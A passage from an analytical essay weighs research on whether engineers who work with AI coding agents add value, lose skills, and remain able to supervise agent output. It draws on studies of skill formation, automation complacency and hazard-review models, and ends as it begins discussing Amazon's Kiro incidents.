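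Better evidence about quality over time comes from an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers, described in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026). In the first phase, AI assistance cut median task completion time by 30.7%. In the second, different developers extended the resulting code without AI. They took about as long, and did about as well, whether or not the original developers had used AI.

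This is good news for the pair, because it suggests that AI-assisted code need not be harder to work with. But all the developers in the second phase were new to the code and couldn't draw on what the first developers had understood. If the first developers had understood less, that wouldn't have affected the result. In Naur's terms, the experiment tested the program text but not the theory. An earlier study of open-source projects, by some of the researchers who did the company study, was also less encouraging. According to its title, the coding tool Cursor "increases short-term velocity and long-term complexity".

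None of these studies measured recovery from failure, the third part of capacity. The company's data included no incidents, and METR timed tasks that developers had planned. Serious failures are rare, so a single company might need several years to collect enough for a study like Ginac's, and by then it would probably be using different agents.

### Would the agent do as well without her?

The comparisons so far are between engineers with agents and engineers without them. A gain for engineers with agents supports the performance claim, but it doesn't show that the pair has anything the agent lacks. By the end of the company study, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. If a developer starts ten agents in the morning and accepts everything they produce, her monthly pull request count goes up even if she contributes nothing after the first request.

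To find out whether working as a pair helps, we also need to know how the agent does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It distinguished *augmentation*, where the combination does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where it does better than either the person or the AI alone.

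On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (augmentation), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (no synergy). Adding the AI tended to help where people outperformed it, while adding people tended to do harm where the AI outperformed them.

A knowledgeable person can make an accurate system worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right. A person who reviews them corrects 30 of the 100 mistakes but also overrules 5% of the correct decisions, which adds 45 new mistakes. Together they make 115 mistakes, 15 more than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 980 correct decisions and the person still corrects 30% of its mistakes, she fixes only 6. The pair then does worse than the AI alone if she overrules more than about 0.6% of the correct decisions. Even if she knows as much as before,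 she has to be much more selective about when to overrule the AI.

Most of the experiments involved decisions of this kind, such as classifying an image or making a forecast. In the much smaller number where people and AI created something, such as a piece of text, the combination tended to do better than either alone. Programming is more like creating than classifying. Also, when an engineer rejects a good change, the result is usually some lost time for the company rather than a new error in the program. The experiments all predate coding agents, so we can't infer much about an engineer and an agent in 2026 from the average loss they found. But the same standard still applies, and a pair has to do better than the agent alone as well as the engineer alone.

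A more recent benchmark, HAI-Eval, applies that standard to programming. Alenezi reports that models alone solved 0.67% of its problems, people alone solved 18.89%, and people working with models solved 31.11%.

The pairs in HAI-Eval did better than they could have by dividing the problems between them. If every problem had gone to whichever of the two could solve it alone, the success rate would have been at most 0.67 + 18.89 = 19.56%. The pairs' rate was 11.55 percentage points higher because people and models solved some problems only by working together. This is the best evidence here that an engineer and an AI can have an ability that neither has alone, much as the team on the *Palau* did.

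HAI-Eval, though, chose problems that were expected to require collaboration, so its result shows that such problems exist but not how common they are at work. Later models may also solve many of them unaided, and the pair would then lose its advantage on those.

If an agent alone does as well as the pair, the ability to do that task has moved from the engineer to the agent rather than spread across both. That might be fine for the task, and someone could still argue for letting the engineer forget how to do it. But they would need evidence that the agent is good enough by itself, and the philosophy of distributed cognition would add nothing to their argument.

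### Where the laboratories still use people

AI companies have the most capable agents and a strong interest in using them fully, so their own figures are some evidence of where people still contribute. OpenAI's estimates for its researchers' agents, as EconoTimes reports them, vary widely by task. Between August and mid-October 2026, agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

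OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Someone who knows an agent's limits will give it fewer tasks it can't do. Part of the agents' record as independent workers therefore reflects the judgment of the people who assign the work.

The figures also leave out what happened when an agent didn't finish a task alone. A researcher might have helped the agent finish with one sentence, done most of the task herself or given up. OpenAI has estimated how well the agent does alone, but it would also need the success rate of the two together to find out what the researcher adds.

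Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports Google DeepMind figures showing that AI made 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes as of September 2026, but only 11.9% of its pull requests were fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

Nearly nine changes out of ten were not autonomous, but it is hard to tell how many of them needed human knowledge, because the definition counts messages regardless of how much they mattered. Huxiu explains that a pull request counted as autonomous if it involved fewer than three rounds of human instruction. A change would therefore not count as autonomous if a researcher typed "keep going" three times, even though she added almost nothing. If the payment engineer had told her agent once that card numbers must never go into logs, and it had then finished the job, the change would have counted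 as autonomous even though her instruction prevented the mistake.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on one of its models, finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the whole process. This resembles the gap between code and releases in the study by Demirer and colleagues. Human knowledge may not be what holds the process back, since training a large model takes months and an enormous amount of electricity whoever writes the code. The laboratory's head said in late November that earlier models had helped to design, build and test the latest ones, and attributed the latest models' strong performance to this help.

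### What the engineer still contributes

These sources agree most on the value of deciding what to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes people as still setting priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding what to scale up and release. This is partly a matter of authority, since OpenAI could reserve these decisions for people even if its agents were better at making them. But the weak growth in releases and downloads suggests that producing more code doesn't settle which code is worth having.

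Knowledge of particular systems probably matters too. At the company that doubled its output, AI use raised the number of pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could be due to chance. He and colleagues connect this with METR's early trial, in which experienced developers slowed down on mature projects. Naur would expect old programs to have the most unwritten reasons behind their design, so an agent working on them would benefit most from someone who remembers those reasons. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, which agents may handle better. The comparison also doesn't show that the developers who knew the old programs best got more out of their agents.

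Expertise in the subject also seems to affect how much people intervene. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a check or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they did this more often when a request required more scientific expertise. The AI's first answers may have been worse on those requests, or the scientists may have been better able to see what was wrong with them. Either way, a scientist without the expertise would have had less idea what to ask for next. (Two of the three researchers work for OpenAI and the third is its paid contractor.)

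The case for keeping other knowledge is weaker. Agents already write most of the code at these companies, so syntax is still the easiest thing to let go. Engineers may soon be able to let go of watching training runs for familiar kinds of trouble too. The skills they can let go also change quickly. An engineer who decided in March 2026 which skills to keep, based on what agents couldn't do, would have had to revise her list by October.

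A fairly simple experiment could show how much the engineer's understanding adds. Researchers would give the same problems in a real payment service to an agent alone, to an agent with an experienced engineer who is new to the service, and to an agent with an engineer who has maintained it for years. If the agent did no better with the new engineer than alone, general engineering skill would be adding nothing on those problems. The difference between the two pairs would show the value of knowing this system. The problems would have to include failures as well as new features, because the two engineers might do equally well at adding a payment method but very differently at finding out why customers are being charged twice.

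## Does the engineer's own knowledge decline?

An engineer who has maintained a payment service for years can add her knowledge of it to an agent's work only if she still has it. There is less evidence than one might expect that working with agents will leave her knowing less, though both sides of the dispute tend to assume it. Most of that evidence concerns people who were learning something new.

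Failing to learn something is different from losing it. A newcomer who lets an agent do the work may never find out where the service replaces card numbers. A colleague who knew this two years ago may have forgotten it. Neither could answer a question about it today, but it takes different studies to detect the two problems. To show that people fail to learn, researchers can compare those who had AI with similar people who did not. To show that people have lost something, they also need to know what those people could do before. (Understanding that goes out of date, as in Ginac's duplicate-charges case, is different again, because the engineer may have forgotten nothing.)

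### Learning a new library

The most relevant experiment on programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), is about learning. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None had used Trio before. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. Half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

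Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, and chance would produce one at least that large in about one in a hundred such experiments. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but that could easily be due to chance. However, 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program, while everyone who had it finished.

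The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Participants without AI typically ran into three errors, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people to debug. That seems plausible, though they did not test it separately.

They also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups:

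| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
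| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people without AI. The 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. These results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning, because the participants chose how to use the assistant and the groups are tiny. Someone who found Trio baffling might have asked for one fix after another, and might have done just as badly on the quiz without any AI.

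The assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because agents require even less from the person. The website experiment by Balepur and colleagues supports this, because students who used a coding agent understood their own code less well than students who used a chatbot.

### When AI raised unaided scores

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70% of those students did. On a test without AI immediately afterward, the students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the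 others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this smaller difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068).

The first result calls for some caution because students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Excluding everyone who admitted to this reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

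The two experiments gave people different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students their main task was to learn, and each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. Most students used the full 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and asked them to finish as fast as they could. An engineer with a long list of tasks is probably closer to the second situation. The tests also differed, since answering multiple-choice questions about gene editing is not much like finding a bug.

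Contractor and Reyes don't claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall, because outside a laboratory many people use it to save time. In their data, the effect of AI also seems to depend on how students used it. Students who had AI do the work for them submitted essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, writing unaided, they did slightly worse than the students who hadn't had AI. But only about six students used AI this way, and they too had chosen how to use it.

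Better evidence comes from six experiments reviewed by Contractor and Reyes, in which researchers randomly steered people toward different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, people steered toward doing more of the thinking themselves, for example by having the AI withhold answers, scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The other two found no clear benefit. In one of the four, a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, an ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their exam grades by 17% compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints avoided most of the drop in exam grades.

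How people use AI seems to affect what they learn, at least among students. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) adds that these experiments can control which version of the tool people get, but not whether they think about its output. A student can click through hints without considering them, and an engineer can ask for an explanation and not read it.

### Practice and effort

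Shen and Tamkin tested people only right after the task, and Contractor and Reyes stopped after a week, so neither experiment shows how long the effects last. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found effects after sessions of only about 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three randomized experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. The AI groups had an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

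| Experiment | People recruited | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved too few of the practice problems, and the AI helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. The second experiment based exclusion on a test taken before the practice, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipping in that experiment was also small enough to be due to chance. Fan's summary of the three experiments gives an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations, which is the figure for the small reading experiment. The second fractions experiment, which was larger and better designed than the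 first, found an effect of 0.20.

In that experiment, participants with AI again chose for themselves how to use it. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI.

Probably no one forgot fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just practiced on a dozen problems, and many of the people with AI had not. Those with AI may also have become less willing to make an effort, especially as their pay didn't depend on their answers. Neither explanation involves losing knowledge, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

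In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at effort. They had 124 adults with university degrees solve puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. For 20 minutes in the middle of a session lasting about an hour, some participants could accept a small penalty to have a simulated AI, which was always right, show them where one object belonged. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to have no help, help with a smaller penalty or help with a larger penalty.

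All three groups got better at solving puzzles alone. Between the first and last rounds, people without help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32, but the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. Final accuracy was about the same in all three, but the group with cheap help took longer than the others.

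The number of times people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved. People who spent more time working on a puzzle before asking improved more. An extra minute of working before asking, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter solving times in the last round. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, because determined people may wait longer and also learn more. But it suggests that an engineer who tries to find a fault for ten minutes before turning to her agent may learn more than one who asks immediately, even if both ask equally often.

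### Eight years of programming puzzles

In the longest study here, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming puzzles and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao did not observe them using AI, but inferred AI-assisted practice from three patterns: solving more problems on the first try, needing fewer attempts per problem and making fewer quick corrections after a failure.

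Among 5,283 active users with no record of competing in two major contests that ban AI, those with a stronger pattern of these habits improved less after ChatGPT came out. Each standard deviation increase in the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, roughly 6% of the average gain of 300. Among the 1,407 who had competed in those contests, the pattern had no clear relationship with improvement. Yao thinks the contests' qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practice more effectively, and screen out those who use it instead of practicing.

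That's plausible, but the evidence for it is fragile. The difference between the two groups depends partly on which users stayed active. The habits also became more common gradually rather than abruptly when AI tools appeared. The change was largest on fairly hard problems, which AI was less likely to solve on the first try. And Codeforces can't stop people from using AI in its contests, so the ratings are an imperfect measure of unaided skill.

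Yao uses "erosion" to mean skill that fails to form, not the decay of existing skill. The relationship was strongest among people who joined after GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, came out in 2021, and close to zero among those who had joined by 2018. This difference could mean that AI interferes with building a skill more than with keeping one. It could also mean that few established users used ChatGPT enough for any effect to appear, since their habits didn't change when it came out.

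### Losing what one had

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in the United States worried about losing skills they already have. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured such a loss.

That study concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software, looking only at procedures done without it. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The estimated drop is 6 percentage points,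 with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study had no comparison group of centers without AI, so it can't rule out others. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have changed with the season or been falling already. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger in centers that started with higher detection rates, and took this to show that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But if some of those centers had started with a lucky three months, their rates would have fallen more anyway.

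Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose such a practised skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a spot, and so searched less carefully when it was off. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised a similar possibility, that people put less effort into their own decisions once AI is there. The difference matters for preventing missed adenomas, because a habit of attention might return within days, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

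Research since then has not settled the matter. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), a Norwegian trial that tracks how often doctors find polyps of at least 5 millimeters, reports that there is still little evidence on whether the software improves or erodes skills over time. It also cites studies from ordinary practice that cast doubt on whether the software helps doctors find more growths.

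In two studies of other professions, however, using an AI assistant seemed to improve some workers' later performance without it. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, which Yao describes, patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and later did a task without it. The senior lawyers did better on that task than lawyers who had never had the assistant. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. Yao also describes a call center where workers handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it.

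Of these groups, the senior lawyers are the most like experienced engineers, and they got better. They may have known enough to learn from the assistant's drafts, as an experienced engineer may learn a new technique from an agent's code. But the lawyers were still drafting, whereas many engineers now hand over whole tasks. Thinking skills can fade without practice, as with the pilots who got worse at mental calculation after four months without flying. Engineers who work with agents are between these cases, and whether their knowledge declines probably depends on how much of the reasoning they still do.

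### Why good work with an agent is misleading

A company can't tell from its usual records whether its engineers are losing knowledge. Fan uses *Y* for what a person produces with AI, and *K*₀ and *K*₁ for what that person can do without it before and after a period of use. The change in the person's own ability is Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀. Records of finished changes measure *Y*, which can rise whether Δ*K* is positive, zero or negative. To know *K*₀ and *K*₁, the company would need someone to test engineers without their agents.

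Wu and colleagues measured how misleading assisted performance can be. They predicted each person's results in the last round from their results in the middle round, when help was available. On average, the predictions were too high for people who had used the help and too low for those who hadn't. Fan describes a similar pattern on an online learning platform after ChatGPT came out. Students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones.

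This happens partly because people often remember more when they have to recall something, notice a mistake or correct it themselves, even though this makes practice slower and less pleasant. An assistant that removes this difficulty improves the work but may also remove the part that taught the person something. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who used AI had fewer errors to fix, and they trailed the others most on questions about fixing errors.

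People can sometimes tell when they have learned less. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants with AI reported learning less than those without it, and some commented that they regretted not paying more attention to how Trio worked. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the later test. Students who had been allowed AI guessed 3 percentage points, close to the real effect of 3.9, while those without it guessed 25.5. But these people were thinking about a short task they had recently finished. An engineer who has used an agent every day for two years may have no recent experience of working without one to compare with.

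### What nobody has measured

The clearest evidence of a decline among engineers is that they fail to learn new concepts and debugging skills when they use AI to finish a task quickly. This seems to happen mostly to those who hand over the work or the debugging. Knowledge of facts and concepts can increase if people have time and a reason to learn. No study here shows that programmers have lost a skill they used to have. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim about the whole population in either direction.

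That leaves out the engineer who matters most to the argument, who has maintained the payment service for years. To find out whether she is losing her skills, researchers would have to test her without AI before and after a year or two of working with agents, and compare her results with those of similar engineers who use agents less. Such a study gets harder to start every month because most engineers already work with agents, and a first test today would miss any skills they have already lost.

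Her understanding of the service is even harder to test. Researchers can give the same quiz on Trio to thousands of people, but questions about one company's payment service are useful only at that company. The service also keeps changing. If she answers fewer questions correctly next year, she may have forgotten how it works, or she may be remembering how it worked before the agent rewrote it. To tell which, a study would need to ask about both the parts that had changed and the parts that had not. The closest existing evidence comes from students who had just built a small website, so they had no earlier understanding of it to lose.

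## Can an engineer who knows less still supervise?

Nobody has measured whether experienced engineers are losing their knowledge, but we can still ask what would happen to the pair if they were. The pair's safety usually depends on the engineer reviewing the agent's work. People often fail at this kind of job even when they know enough, so a bad review doesn't prove that the reviewer knew too little.

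### Failing to look

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of how people work with automated systems and discusses two related problems. *Complacency* means monitoring a system less closely than it requires, and it appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. *Automation bias* means accepting a system's output without enough checking. According to the review, attention plays a central part in both. Experts have these problems as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions to check get rid of them.

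In their article on surgery, Vaishya and Vaish describe two kinds of error that overreliance leads to. An error of *commission* is following a wrong recommendation, and an error of *omission* is failing to act because the system gave no warning. The engineer who approved the log line may have made both, since she accepted a bad change and might have looked harder if the agent had mentioned card numbers.

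Knowledge offers only limited protection against wrong advice from AI. Vaishya and Vaish report that wrong AI suggestions have led doctors in radiology and pathology to reverse diagnoses they had already got right. They also think a language model's advice is especially easy to accept, because a fluent, coherent recommendation makes people less likely to work out an alternative. A coding agent's summary of its own change is this kind of advice.

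Engineers don't simply trust AI output, though. *AIDev* (2026), a paper on a dataset of coding agents' work, cites research in which developers searched and checked more when they knew AI had written the code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output than trusted it. The study also followed professional engineers over time and found that their work shifted modestly toward checking. But agents made more mistakes at the time of that survey, and people may check less as mistakes become rarer.

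### Looking without being able to judge

A reviewer may also study a change carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is safe. Ginac points out that Parasuraman and Manzey's model explicitly excludes this case, in which people rely on a system because they lack the knowledge to check it. The remedies also differ. A reviewer who isn't looking may need fewer changes to review and more time for each, while one who can't judge the change needs to learn how the service works or pass the review to a colleague who knows.

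A company's records don't show whether reviewers approved code because it was correct or because they missed its faults. In 2024 Amazon reported that its developers had shipped 79% of the code changes one AI tool had generated for review without further changes. As Ginac says, the code may simply have been correct, but the figure would also be high if the reviewers were tired, trusted the tool too much or didn't understand the code. Sending everything to a senior engineer helps only if her understanding of the system is up to date, and the extra reading may make her less attentive.

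The two problems may reinforce each other. Ginac cites a survey of knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. People who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. An engineer who feels that she no longer knows the system might therefore check the agent's work less, when she is already worse at checking it. This is a guess, because the survey covered knowledge workers in general, not engineers specifically, and didn't measure their knowledge or their mistakes.

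### The hazards missing from the list

A reviewer also has to think of things the agent left out. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a mathematical model of this problem in safety engineering, where people try to identify everything that could go wrong with a product such as a robot. Siddique argues that people who read an AI's analysis first become worse at finding what it missed. The "competence shadow" is this narrowing of their search, and it has four causes:

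1. **Framing.** The AI's draft suggests what kinds of hazard to consider. For a robot that looks after elderly people at home, a draft may concentrate on mechanical faults and collisions. The reviewer may then not think about how someone with dementia would react to the robot.
2. **Attention.** Checking the items on a list is a task with a clear end, but looking for missing items isn't. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking.
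3. **Confidence.** A reviewer who thinks of a hazard that the AI didn't list may doubt herself and drop it.
4. **Time.** Managers see the AI finish a draft in minutes and give people less time for the whole analysis.

Suppose the payment engineer had asked her agent about the risks of adding the log line, and it had answered that the log might fill the disk or slow the service. She could check both risks carefully and never think about who reads the logs.

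The model predicts what share of the hazards a person and an AI will find together. Let *q*A be the share that the AI finds alone and *q*H the share that the person finds alone. If the AI goes first and one person reviews its list, the expected share is:

*Q* = *q*A + (1 − *q*A) · *a* · *g* · *q*H

The first term is what the AI found, since the model assumes that the reviewer never deletes a correct item. The second term is what she adds, which can only be hazards that the AI missed. She finds these at a fraction of her usual rate. The anchoring factor *a* combines the effects of framing, attention and confidence, and *g* is the effect of having less time.

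In Siddique's example, the AI finds 65% of hazards alone and the person finds 85%. The anchoring factor is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. Managers cut the available time by 40%, so *g* is 0.6. The result is:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

When a person who would have found 85% of the hazards alone starts from the AI's list, the two together find only 68%, which is 3 percentage points more than the AI finds by itself.

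Siddique also models human-first work, in which she makes her own list before asking the AI what she has missed. The formula becomes:

*Q* = *q*H + (1 − *q*H) · *r* · (1 − *b*) · *q*A

Here *r* is the share of the AI's new suggestions that she accepts, and *b* is how much her list narrows the AI's search. With *r* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3, she and the AI together find 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 90%.

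Now suppose the engineer has forgotten so much that she would find only half the hazards on her own. The table applies Siddique's formulas to her, and also to a much better AI that finds 95% of hazards by itself.

| | Engineer finds 85% alone | Engineer finds 50% alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds 65% alone, AI first | 68% | 67% |
| AI finds 65% alone, engineer first | 90% | 66% |
| AI finds 95% alone, AI first | 95% | 95% |
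| AI finds 95% alone, engineer first | 92% | 73% |

With Siddique's AI, the engineer's loss of knowledge causes a drop of about 1 percentage point if the AI goes first and 24 points if she does. How much her knowledge matters therefore depends largely on who goes first.

A company that always lets the agent go first could still find nearly as many hazards even if its engineers forgot a great deal, but only because it was hardly using their knowledge in the first place.

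Before the engineer's knowledge declines, the pair scores 17 points lower at finding hazards than she would alone, but afterward it scores about 17 points higher. A test that compared the pair with the engineer alone would then show a large benefit from AI. That result could easily mislead, because the pair now finds slightly fewer hazards than before.

### How far to trust the model

Siddique says that these parameters are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison between the two orders of work also depends on how much time people get. By Siddique's definition, time pressure affects the engineer's first pass in human-first work, but the formula leaves this out. If her time is cut by 40% there too, she finds 51% of the hazards on her first pass, and the total falls from 90% to about 67%, slightly less than with the AI first. With full time in both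 cases, human-first work leads by 90% to 70%. Going first lets her contribute what she knows, but it improves the result only if her employer gives her enough time.

Another arrangement in the paper has people and the AI work separately and then merge their lists. Siddique gives it a score of 88%, compared with 68% for AI-first review, but the first figure assumes three people and the second assumes one. The formulas give 84% and 68% with one person in each arrangement, and 88% and 73% with three. Working separately still does much better, but the gap is about 15 points instead of 20.

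The quality of the AI also matters a great deal. According to the formula, an AI would have to find about 84% of hazards alone for AI-first review to match the knowledgeable engineer working without AI. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, which doesn't follow from its own formula. Siddique thought current language models fell well short of the threshold on most safety analysis.

If the AI finds 95% of hazards, it is better to let it go first even when the engineer is knowledgeable, because in the human-first model her list narrows its search and she rejects some of its good suggestions. This favors relying on very good agents, but her knowledge would still be worth having if the company used it well. If the two made separate lists and their misses were independent, together they would miss 0.75% of hazards while she knew the system well, and 2.5% after she had forgotten much of it.

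Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can make skilled people do worse. Siddique cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which using AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI wasn't good at. The experiment doesn't show whether the consultants would have done better by working first and consulting the AI afterward.

### What developers do with agents around

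If agents made developers complacent, developers might also put less effort into their own work. To look for this, *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared the behavior of 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. It also included a control group of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity.

The developers' coding effort stayed about the same, and they did somewhat more testing by all three of the study's measures. The biggest change was that their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the control repositories, so Awan attributes this to wider changes in software development rather than to the arrival of agents.

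This is evidence against the simple claim that working with an agent makes people careless. It is weaker evidence that they still understand the code. An agent can write a long description or an extra test in seconds, so neither shows what the developer knows. The control group may also have used AI, because a developer can get help from a chatbot without leaving a trace in the repository. If AI tools had loosened review everywhere, this comparison would not detect it.

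If reviewers everywhere read less closely than they used to, the last check before a change goes live is weaker. This affects the shop's customers in much the same way whether or not agents caused it.

### The paradox of supervision

Engineers who use agents heavily have noticed the problem themselves. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. It describes a "paradox of supervision": using the company's Claude models well requires supervising them, and supervising them requires the coding skills that people may lose by using Claude too much. One employee worried much less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely.

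The interviews suggest how this could happen. One person said that tracking down a hard bug used to involve reading a lot of code and documentation that turned out to be irrelevant, which taught them how the system worked. Claude now goes straight to the problem, so they learn much less along the way. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior colleague. Only someone with experience would have seen what was wrong with it.

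Another engineer compared his use of Claude to his use of Google Maps. At first he used Maps only for routes he didn't know, but now he follows it on his daily commute and trusts that it has checked the alternatives. Trusting a reliable tool this way is sensible, but it can also lead a person to stop noticing when the tool is wrong.

These engineers still supervised Claude closely at the time, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. But Anthropic's records show supervision falling. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per coding session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without a person stepping in rose from 9.8 to 21.2.

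Some of the engineers weren't worried. One admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. Another thought that trying out ideas faster had helped him learn. A third objected that people who call themselves rusty are assuming programming will someday go back to what it was. This objection is a good reply to someone who wants to keep writing code by hand, but it doesn't address supervision, which engineers are doing more of.

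The survey records opinions, so it can't show that anyone had become a worse supervisor. The respondents were not anonymous, and the most engaged users may have been more likely to answer. The company also sells the tool in question, which probably makes the worries more credible and the enthusiasm less so. The worry has continued since the models of 2025. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* reported that Addy Osmani, now at Anthropic, finds nothing in his daily work forces him to think critically.

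### What happened at Amazon

People often cite Amazon as a real case of failed supervision. In November 2025 the company made Kiro, its own coding agent, the recommended tool for its developers. Two sets of incidents followed within four months, and Amazon disputes the press accounts of both.

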